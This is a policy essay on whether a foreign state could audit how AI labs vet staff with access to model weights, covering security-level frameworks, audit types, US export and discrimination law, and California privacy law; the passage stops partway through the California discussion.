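# Why a foreign state cannot easily audit how AI labs vet their staff

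## What a foreign state would ask to see, and why

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, therefore guard their weights against thieves and foreign intelligence services. As part of this work, they vet staff, checking before and during employment whether they can trust each person with sensitive access.

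Vetting is normally a domestic matter between an employer, an employee and sometimes the employer's government. But if states agreed to secure model weights, each would depend on the staff of companies it does not regulate, and might want evidence that someone had checked those staff properly. The amount of evidence it could get, and the burden on everyone else, would depend on what it asked to see.

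### Why inspecting the machines is not enough

Suppose two states promise each other that every lab on their territory will protect the weights of its most capable models from theft. The state that wants evidence of this is the verifying state, and the state under whose law the lab operates is the host state. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. The verifying state cares because a model stolen from a lab in the host state could end up with a third country or a criminal group that has made no such promise.

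Inspectors could check much of the protection around model weights by looking at equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the strongest version might look like. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, government and data-centre firms. In its design, the weights sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves" with no path to the internet. Only tested and signed code runs there, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth stops anyone from sending the weights out even if the other defences fail.

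People still have to work inside this arrangement. Someone approves the code, and someone loads and carries the encrypted physical media used for any transfer too large for the bandwidth cap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, gives a further reason for doubt: an attacker can disrupt an important service and count on staff to connect forbidden equipment in their hurry to repair it. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

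Thiergart and colleagues partly address this with dual authorization, under which no one person can carry out a critical operation on the weights. An insider would then need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague. The verifying state would still want to know about the people who can copy or move the weights. RAND recommended authorizing fewer of them as one of the steps labs could take immediately, which would also leave fewer people whose vetting a foreign state might ask about.

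An agreement that covered research know-how as well as weights would apply to many more people. RAND notes that algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise.

### Vetting one researcher

When a lab wants a researcher for the team that runs training jobs inside the enclave, it first confirms who she is and whether she may lawfully do the work. It also looks for a criminal record and compares her name with government lists of restricted parties. For most employees, checks like these could reasonably be enough. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, proposes only status and list screening for most staff, with deeper checks for those whose access could do more harm.

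Her access could do more harm, so the lab also reviews her foreign contacts. Just Security takes the content of this review from US arms-export rules, which direct firms to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties. Other conduct that suggests she might divert technology also counts. None of this proves disloyalty, so the reviewer has to decide whether a relationship gives someone leverage over her, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

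If the job involves classified information, she also needs a security clearance, a government's formal decision that she may have access to it. The lab cannot grant one. For sensitive jobs without classified work, Just Security suggests that labs adapt SEAD-4, the criteria US agencies use for clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. She would fill in a detailed questionnaire to support the assessment.

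Monitoring then continues for as long as she has access. A new debt, an unreported trip or an odd pattern of file requests can prompt a new review of whether she should keep it.

By this stage the lab, the government or both hold a vetting file on her. The file covers her identity, history, finances, foreign contacts and interviews, as well as the assessor's reasoning. It also contains a fair amount of information about people who didn't apply for the job, such as relatives and referees.

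### How vetting scales with access

Most of this literature uses the scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop. SL3 is the first to include insiders. SL5 covers the most capable state institutions in the world, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out a parallel scale for know-how. Insider-risk controls appear at its third level, and the top two levels could require intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

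Thiergart and colleagues turn the idea into rules for individual jobs. A lab assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the access it gives, and reviews the assignment every year. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that US clearance applicants fill in, but the lab may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully access.

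| Level | Screening | Obligations the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Adds travel notification and acknowledgement of dual authorization |
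| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Adds special rules for custodians of weights and restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for people at the lowest level and every 13 months for those at the highest. It also screens people again when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a warning sign. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always go in pairs.

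Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, and they doubt that it is strong enough. Whether SL5 needs government involvement in vetting is one of their listed open questions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, lean towards thinking that SL5 as a whole does. They estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. For SL5 they allow at least five years, with active help from national security agencies, including counterintelligence support. (The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which looks ambitious beside that estimate.)

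As a lab's vetting improves, more of it is likely to rest on government information, and the host state will be least willing to let a foreign state inspect that part.

### What outsiders know about practice in 2026

There is little public evidence on how labs vet their staff, and much of it concerns security in general. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) states flatly that no company was meeting SL3, and so none could be expected to stop insider threats. If Gekker and colleagues are right about how long it takes to reach SL3, a lab that started then could have reached it by now, so the statement is weak evidence about labs today.

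A lab's own description of its security level may not help much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that its levels follow RAND's goals and principles but not RAND's benchmarks. Two labs could therefore both claim level 3 while taking quite different steps before giving someone access. The same developer recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but insists that the whole field must adopt it together. An international agreement might meet that condition if the parties could check compliance.

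The most detailed recent account is a Reuters story about OpenAI, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Most of OpenAI's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The story followed the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

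OpenAI disputes some of the implications and told Reuters that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

These complaints are about how widely access spread, not how carefully OpenAI screened people. But the more people have access, the more people a lab has to vet deeply. If OpenAI has accurately described where it keeps the weights, an agreement limited to weights might apply to a fairly small group there. An agreement that also covered research secrets could apply to most of its engineers.

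Vetting has not been one of the industry's top priorities. Gekker and colleagues include enhanced background checks among their priority areas, but the leaders and experts they consulted did not rank them among the ten most important. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits.

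### Rules, records and judgments

"Auditing the vetting" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over whether a foreign state could do it depends on which one people mean. Suppose a lab declares that sixty people have access to its model weights.

- In an audit of rules, the auditor checks that a written vetting policy exists and is adequate. For example, she reads the policy and confirms that it orders a new screening every 13 months for anyone who can move weights.
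- In an audit of records, the auditor checks, usually on a sample, that the lab carried out the required steps for particular people. She picks fifteen of the sixty and looks for a dated entry showing that each interview and screening took place, without reading the answers.
- In an audit of judgments, the auditor reads vetting files and decides afresh whether each person should have been trusted. She opens one researcher's file, finds a brother employed by a foreign ministry, and asks whether the assessor was right to let it pass.

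An audit of rules is easy for the lab to accommodate but proves little, since the lab may ignore its own policy. An audit of records would catch a lab that skips steps, but not a lazy or corrupt assessor who completes every step and approves everyone. Only an audit of judgments could catch this, and the auditors would need to see nearly everything in the vetting file.

Much of the vetting exists to find people whom foreign governments might influence, and the verifying state is itself a foreign government. Its auditor would learn which foreign ties the host state notices and which it overlooks. Any state strong enough to demand such an agreement is probably also among the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

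The parties also want different things. The verifying state wants evidence that would hold up even if the host state were cheating. The host state wants credit for compliance without exposing its counterintelligence methods or the names of people worth recruiting. The lab wants to hire quickly and keep its secrets; Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The employee wants to keep her job and her privacy, and perhaps to correct mistakes in her file. She gains the least from a foreign audit, even though the file covers most of her life. Her consent would not resolve the host state's objections, and she might still object to an audit that the host state had approved.

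### What the Oxford Martin study found

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most thorough treatment of verification in this area. The researchers are fairly optimistic overall. They think that with a few years of serious work, states could verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but they are much less hopeful about verifying rules about people.

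They consider personnel in several roles, and the one closest to vetting is what they call verifiable personnel controls. Here a state tries to show that an institution manages its people as an agreement requires, and that no additional people are present. A state can fairly easily let another state examine a known person or team, but it can hardly demonstrate that no undeclared team exists. In the example above, the lab could produce records for all sixty declared people without showing that there is no sixty-first.

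The study offers a partial answer for chips. Computing power is finite, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for hidden work. Accounting for most of the staff doesn't give the same assurance, because one undeclared administrator could be enough to lose the weights. The enclave might narrow this gap. If the verifying state trusted the hardware that logs who enters and who approves a transfer, it could compare those logs with the declared list. That would make part of the problem one of verifying machines, where the study's optimism has a better basis.

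Harack and colleagues also describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because evidence of compliance can expose things a state needs to hide. They say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the point at issue, and how much the other side could learn anyway through its own intelligence work. One of their examples is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked.

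A vetting file does badly on the first two counts. It is sensitive, and an auditor who wants one fact from it, such as whether the interview took place, may see everything else on the page. Harack and colleagues expect data-centre inspections, by contrast, to go well because an inspector walking past racks of chips learns little beyond what she came to check. Nuclear inspectors also had to check objects without learning their secrets, and did so by covering parts of an object or measuring it only from outside. An audit of vetting records with the answers hidden works in much the same way.

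In a footnote the authors go further and call monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible". They are comparing ways to govern AI development as a whole, where a state would have to keep track of anyone with the relevant skills. Checking the vetting of sixty declared people is a much narrower task, so their judgment should be applied here with some caution. They also set aside most questions about personal and corporate secrets, because they think methods good enough to reassure an intelligence agency would probably protect individuals too. This seems right for methods that keep the data hidden, but it does not help when the law gives an employee a say over who sees the file.

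### Employees as witnesses

Some proposals instead treat staff as a source of evidence about what their lab is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. They cite strong precedent and the wide range of claims that such programmes could help verify, from development practices to chip production. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can interview declared nuclear staff during its inspections.

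A foreign state could interview a lab's employees about what they have seen instead of auditing their vetting files, which record what others have found out about them. An employee can choose her words in an interview and leave out her private life. She could still reveal that the lab lets people into the enclave before their checks are complete. Interviews may be better than an audit of records for finding that kind of failure, since the lab keeps the records and could alter them.

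Harack and colleagues accept that interviews help when the stakes are low. They see severe limits when the stakes are high, because a cheating state could keep witnesses away from the interviewers or employ only people of proven loyalty. Scher and Thiergart assume an equally determined opponent, a well-resourced state trying to cheat, but they also assume substantial political will for cooperation. Much may depend on that second assumption, because a host state has some reason to let its researchers talk if it wants the agreement to last, but none if it is already cheating.

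Strict vetting makes it harder for foreign inspectors to interview staff. A lab that follows the SL5 draft would staff its enclave with people chosen partly for their resistance to foreign approaches, and would require them to report foreign contacts, including an interview with a foreign inspector. Unless the agreement exempted such interviews and protected the employees who took part, those who know most about the weights would also have the most reason to say nothing.

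## Screening by nationality: US export rules against discrimination law

Nationality is the easiest part of a vetting file for an outsider to check, because a passport is usually enough. A verifying state might therefore ask a lab to keep citizens of certain countries away from its model weights and to prove that it has done so.

An American lab would have trouble agreeing to screen staff by nationality. US export rules sometimes require an employer to deny a foreign employee access to a technology, but an employer that goes further than those rules require can break US discrimination law. In June 2026 the US government used the export rules to control access to an AI model for the first time, and the developer's own staff were among those who lost access.

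### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter telling it to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement took effect immediately and covered foreign persons inside the United States.

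In US export law, a foreign person is someone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident (green-card holder), or protected refugee or asylee. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the looser term "foreign national" and said the order covered foreign nationals on the company's own staff. Green-card holders are foreign nationals but not foreign persons, and under the letter's wording they could have kept their access.

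The government was worried about the safeguards on Anthropic's models, not about its employees. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got round its safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its foreign staff lost access because of the legal tool Lutnick chose, and neither side had suggested that any of them was a risk.

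Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people who open an account do not state their nationality and can easily disguise their location. An employer, by contrast, knows who its employees are and what entitles them to work, so Anthropic could presumably have identified the foreign persons on its staff within a day or so. The order would then have required it to cut off their access, since without a licence each use of the models by a foreign person would have counted as an illegal export.

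The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

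On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters saw his letter, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on this and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of the terms covered who works at Anthropic or how it vets its staff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

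A verifying state would have reason to worry about this episode. If it had spent months agreeing with Anthropic on a list of staff with access, that list would have been out of date by the evening of 12 June, and the host state would not have had to explain why.

### How showing something to a colleague becomes an export

The order rested on the deemed-export rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these regulations, which cover civilian goods and know-how with possible military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule on the ground that people disclose technical secrets most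 effectively by working side by side.

The employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one. The bureau's examples show how much turns on paperwork:

- An Indian citizen with permanent residency in the UK counts as British. If she later gets a US green card, the rule no longer applies to her at all.
- An Indian citizen who spent three years at an organization on the Entity List, a US blacklist, may still take an American job. Her employer needs a licence only for technology that would need one to go to India.
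- If she is on sabbatical from that organization and still its employee, the bureau treats a release to her as a release to the organization, and the employer needs a licence even for technology that it could otherwise share freely with Indians.

Only the last of the three examples concerns a current tie to anyone, which a counterintelligence officer would probably ask about first. When a person's status is unclear, the bureau also considers family, professional and financial ties, among other things. In its licensing guidelines, it asks firms to submit the person's passport, visa, work authorization and résumé with a licence application, along with the firm's technology control plan, a set of written procedures on who may access controlled material. Personnel screening is a standard part of such a plan.

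According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, its policy is to grant a licence if US policy would allow the technology to go to the person's home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable, and the firm accepts the attached conditions. Shipman & Goodwin's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* explains that employers who sponsor workers for certain visas must also tell the immigration authorities if the job will need an export licence. In industries that handle controlled technology, the US government therefore already holds part of the vetting file on many foreign staff, and a verifying state that wanted the file would have to ask both the government and the firm.

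US export rules also differ in how they define nationality. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for weapons and military know-how, use a wider test than the EAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, explains that a release under ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Older guidance in the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds country of birth. The same researcher could count as British under the EAR but as British, Indian and Kenyan under ITAR. An agreement that restricted access by nationality would have to specify which test it used, and her current passport might not show every nationality that counted.

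The rule also applies to American technology abroad. The re-export regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers a release outside the United States to a citizen of a third country, with some exceptions. If a US lab's London office showed controlled technology to an Indian colleague, that would count as a re-export to India.

Lawyers doubted that any of this applied to people who only send prompts to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bureau did not already have it. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in particular countries, but applied it to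 every foreign person anywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Staff who handle the weights are in a different legal position from customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer never sees the technology inside the model, but that giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the best fit for export law. Because the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model, a control on weights alone would fall on the developer's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

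The June order was harder to defend legally as applied to customers than as applied to the lab staff whose vetting matters to a verifying state. An order limited to model weights would be easier to defend in court, and it would probably face less pressure to be lifted because it wouldn't affect customers. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list. Its successor abandoned that rule in May 2025, but another letter to a single company could have much the same effect. Just Security cites reporting by The Information that officials had already suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that June.

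### What an employer may do with a passport

Without an order like Lutnick's, an American lab has much less freedom to sort its staff by nationality. The main statute is section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code. According to the Justice Department's *Unfair Immigration-Related Employment Practices* (2007), it bars employers from rejecting job applicants or firing staff because of national origin. It also bars them from doing so because of citizenship status if the person is a "protected individual", a group that includes US citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and asylees.

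The people whom an employer may not reject over their citizenship status are almost the same group that export law exempts from the deemed-export rule, so a careful employer can obey both laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines part of its exemption by citing section 1324b.

A different statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits national-origin discrimination by companies as large as the main labs. It covers the terms of a job as well as hiring and firing, so it would apply to a lab that hired an Iranian-born engineer and then kept her out of the enclave that holds the model weights because of her birthplace. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not forbid an employer from requiring citizenship unless the employer uses the requirement to disguise national-origin discrimination. Some federal courts have held that an older civil-rights law gives non-citizens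 further protection.

A lab therefore has some room to treat an engineer on a work visa differently because she is not a US person, but much less room to do so because she is Chinese rather than Canadian. The second distinction would matter more to a state worried about espionage.

Employers have got into trouble by assuming that export law permitted more than it did. General Motors combined its check that new staff could legally work with its assessment of whether export rules restricted what they could see. According to the National Law Review, this led the company to demand unnecessary documents from new employees who were not US citizens. In a settlement with the Justice Department, it agreed to separate the two processes, retrain its staff, and stop requiring green-card holders to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment.

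The Justice Department announced its action on 18 April 2023 and released a fact sheet for employers with it, according to Hogan Lovells' *US export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination* (2023). The current version of the fact sheet, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), states that investigators had found employers breaking the law because they misunderstood the export rules.

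JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* summarizes the Justice Department's advice that employers should not cite the EAR or ITAR as a reason to hire only US citizens, because neither contains any requirement about hiring. The department also objects to blanket policies of hiring only "US persons", the export-law term for everyone who is not a foreign person. Another JD Supra commentary adds that the department expects employers to allow reasonable time for an export licence before rejecting an otherwise qualified applicant. In effect, a firm should first choose whom to hire, then deal with the export rules only for those who will handle controlled material.

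This order of steps limits what a lab could show a foreign auditor. A lab that collected every employee's foreign passports to produce on request would come close to repeating General Motors' mistake.

The Justice Department tried to enforce the same reading against SpaceX, the rocket company, in August 2023. It alleged that between 2018 and 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had refused to hire them, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and green-card holders. A federal judge in Texas halted the case that November over how the department's administrative judges are appointed, and the department dropped it in February 2025. No court decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so the case is weak evidence about the law, but it shows that an employer's legal risk depends partly on who runs the department.

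### Whether a foreign state's demand would count

Both statutes contain exceptions for security. Section 1324b permits discrimination by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order, or federal, state or local government contract requires it, according to PolicyRisk's *Unfair Immigration-related Employment Practices*. The Attorney General can also approve a citizenship rule that a firm needs to do business with a government agency.

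Title VII's exception is narrower. It lets an employer refuse a job, or entry to the premises where the work is done, to someone who has not met a requirement imposed "in the interest of the national security of the United States". The requirement must come from a security programme under a US statute or executive order.

A request from a foreign ministry meets neither test. On 12 June Anthropic could bar a French employee on a work visa from Fable 5 because the Commerce Secretary required a licence the company did not have. If a foreign government had asked Anthropic to bar her for being French, no exception to discrimination law would have applied.

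Since 1991, Title VII has excused employers from complying with it when doing so would break a foreign country's law, but only for workplaces in that country. A US lab might therefore be able to follow the verifying state's rules about staff at an office in that state, but not at its enclave in California.

An agreement between the two governments might change the legal position, depending on how the United States implemented it. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress legislates, so a lab could not safely rely on the agreement alone. If a statute or valid executive order restricted weight access by citizenship, section 1324b's exception would very probably apply. Title VII would be harder to satisfy because the lab would have to show that the rule served American national security, which seems arguable if the agreement protects American weights as well as foreign ones.

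Courts would probably read such a rule narrowly. Older US commercial treaties with Japan and several other countries allow foreign companies to choose executives of their own nationality for their US operations. Federal appeals courts have read this as permission to favor people by citizenship, but not by race or national origin. A clause that excluded US citizens based on their birthplace would also face a serious constitutional challenge.

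Even a well-drafted statute would leave the host state in charge of the criteria. If the verifying state later wanted to add a country to the list, an American official would have to issue a new rule before any lab could safely act on the change, and that official could refuse. It would be much simpler for the verifying state to accept the host state's own rules on nationality and ask only for evidence that labs follow them.

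### Washington's rule for foreign defence firms

The United States has made the kind of demand on foreign companies that its own labs would find hard to accept. When an American defence company sends technical data to a manufacturer in Canada or Australia, ITAR still applies to the data. The State Department worries that an employee there with ties to a third country might pass it on. Section 126.18 of ITAR, in force since August 2011, lets the foreign firm share unclassified material with its regular employees, including those with other nationalities, without separate US approval for each. In return, the firm must have effective procedures to prevent diversion, a condition it can meet in either of two ways.

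A firm can either rely on a security clearance from its own government, in which case the file stays with that government, or screen staff itself and have each sign a non-disclosure agreement. If it screens them itself, it looks for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, and Just Security proposes that AI labs do the same. The regulation's list of such contacts includes keeping a home in one of these countries or drawing a salary from it. As Just Security notes, nationality alone does not bar anyone. But the firm must presume that an employee with substantive contacts poses a risk of diversion, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

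A firm that screens its own staff must keep the records for five years and give them to the State Department's export-control office, or that office's agents, if they request them for law-enforcement purposes. This is a precedent for one state auditing how a private company in another state vets its staff. The office can audit the records, and it can sometimes judge individuals too, because it makes the final decision on anyone with substantive contacts. But the rule covers only unclassified material, and a right to demand records during an investigation falls short of regular inspection.

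The arrangement followed years of conflict between US export rules and the laws of friendly states. US approvals had previously taken into account foreign workers' other nationalities, and often their country of birth. A Canadian citizen could lose an assignment in Canada because of where she was born, although Canadian human-rights law forbids employers to discriminate by national or ethnic origin. Complaints against General Dynamics Land Systems in Ontario and Bell Helicopter in Quebec ended in settlements.

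The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar problem in a 2015 case about pilot training. Bombardier's training centre in Montreal had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, under his Canadian licence because US authorities had denied him clearance to train under his American one. The court found for Bombardier because the evidence did not show that Latif's origins played a part in the American decision. But it warned that a company could be liable if it blindly followed a foreign authority's discriminatory decision. That warning would also apply to a Canadian AI lab that removed someone from its weights team at a foreign state's request.

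Australian defence companies asked permission in advance by applying for temporary exemptions from state and territory discrimination laws. They argued that without an exemption they could not get American equipment and would lose work. Boeing's Australian business obtained one in Queensland in 2003, and BAE Systems Australia did so in Victoria in 2008. The exemptions generally came with conditions. Some workers lost legal protection so that their employers could comply with US export rules, but an Australian body had heard the case and set the terms.

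Section 126.18 reduced the conflict by moving the test from a person's origins to her contacts. Canada then strengthened its own screening programme for companies that handle controlled goods, and the State Department agreed to accept registration under it. Screening for contacts will still affect some people more because of their origins. Canadians born in Iran, for example, are more likely than their colleagues to travel there or have relatives there. But one who left as a child and never went back should now pass.

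Foreign firms tolerate the rule mainly because they need what the United States sells. A manufacturer that refuses may lose its place in a fighter-jet programme, and its own government usually wants the jets too. The arrangement is also one-sided, because Canada and Australia have no right to read the screening records of the American company that supplied the data.

A state that wanted to verify vetting at American labs would lack this leverage unless it supplied something those labs could not easily do without. The United States is better placed to use such leverage on foreign labs. It could supply advanced chips or American model weights only to labs that screen their staff and keep the records for US inspectors. This would probably be easier to set up than a mutual arrangement, but it would give other states no evidence about American labs.

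### Barring a nationality or judging the person

Some American politicians think that judging people by their contacts is not enough. In January 2026 eleven senators urged Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese citizens from his department's 17 national laboratories. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were cleared to work there in fiscal 2024, according to an agency summary of an Epoch Times report carried by The Tribune. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen to support the state's intelligence work, and that Beijing intimidates people overseas. An honest scientist could therefore come under pressure that no background check would have predicted. They added that the department could not properly vet so many people, particularly when China hides their links to the Communist Party.

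The argument about pressure is serious, because vetting cannot discover a threat that nobody has made yet. But vetting can often discover what would make a threat work, such as parents or a business in China. A bar on Chinese citizens would also miss a naturalized American whose parents live in China. The argument about numbers is weaker for AI weights. A government department may be unable to look closely at 3,200 people, but a lab could look closely at a weights team of sixty.

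Just Security takes the opposite view, that screening should depend on an individual's contacts and conduct. It cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and a count in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Beijing is trying to recruit the same people, so American labs that turned them away might strengthen Chinese ones. These figures overstate the effect of a bar on foreign persons, because many foreign-born researchers are now US citizens or permanent residents, and some of the foreign-educated were born American. The effect could still be large for a lab that depends on a few specialists.

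Even this argument allows some exclusion by nationality. ITAR has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, and a lab cannot always tell in advance whether a model's output will count as military technical data. Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep Chinese staff away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, while allowing them to work with the models more generally. It notes that the EAR has exceptions for citizens of partner countries but no equivalent for Chinese nationals. Labs would need a licence for each Chinese national before that person could work with controlled technology.

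Other governments may see a nationality rule as a judgement on their own citizens. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the June order showed people in allied countries that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight if Washington wished. It predicts that such moves will push those countries towards building their own. A verifying state asked to rely on American vetting might reasonably want to know whether that vetting treated its citizens as suspects. China is unlikely to be satisfied with a rule that excludes all its nationals, even if the rule is easy to check.

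A blanket nationality bar would be the easiest policy to audit. If the agreement had settled which nationality counts, an auditor could check the passports of fifteen of the sixty people in an afternoon. She would learn very little about whether any of them could resist a bribe. The lab might learn much more by judging people's contacts and conduct, but an auditor could confirm that it had judged well only by reviewing those judgments.

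The two states could base a compromise on Section 126.18. They could agree on a fixed list of contacts that every lab must ask about, and the auditor could check that each employee had answered every question and that someone had recorded a decision. Labs would redact the answers unless a particular case gave cause for concern, so the auditor could review a lab's judgment only in those cases. The states would have to settle in advance who could open a file and on what evidence.

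## Privacy law and the vetting file in California and Europe

A list of redacted answers is useful to an auditor only if the lab wrote the answers down and may lawfully show them to her. Privacy law affects both what the lab records and what it may disclose, and the law can differ between two offices of the same company.

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff, with its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in London and Dublin. Forty of the sixty people with weight access work in San Francisco, twelve in London and eight in Dublin. A foreign government writes to each office asking for the vetting files of its staff with weight access. No treaty covers the request, but the lab sells its products in that country and would like to cooperate, so its lawyers look for a lawful way to comply.

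### San Francisco: a file that may not exist

California law affects what goes into the forty files long before anyone asks to see them. The main statute, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), applies mostly when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. It would usually cover a firm hired to look into a researcher's foreign contacts.

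The lab must tell the researcher before it orders such a report, and she must authorize it in writing. CalChamber's guide *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* lists what the notice must contain: the purpose, nature and scope of the investigation, the name of the investigating firm, and her right to see that firm's file on her. The notice must also state where she can find out whether her information will leave the United States, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). If she wants a copy of the report, the lab must send her one within three business days of receiving it (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1786.16*).

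Some security specialists think this makes serious vetting impossible. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that the act "in effect" prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. His worry is reasonable, because if a foreign service had already recruited the researcher, it could learn from her copy of the report what the investigators had noticed.

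But the act has more gaps than his testimony suggests. It covers an employer's own inquiries only when they involve certain public records, such as arrests, convictions, court judgments and tax liens, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains. A lab's security team could interview the researcher and her referees, or ask about her travel, without triggering the act. If an outside firm writes the report, the text in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009) lets the firm withhold sources it used only for that report, although she might get them through a lawsuit. The duties to notify her and give her a copy do not apply when the employer already suspects her of wrongdoing, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows.

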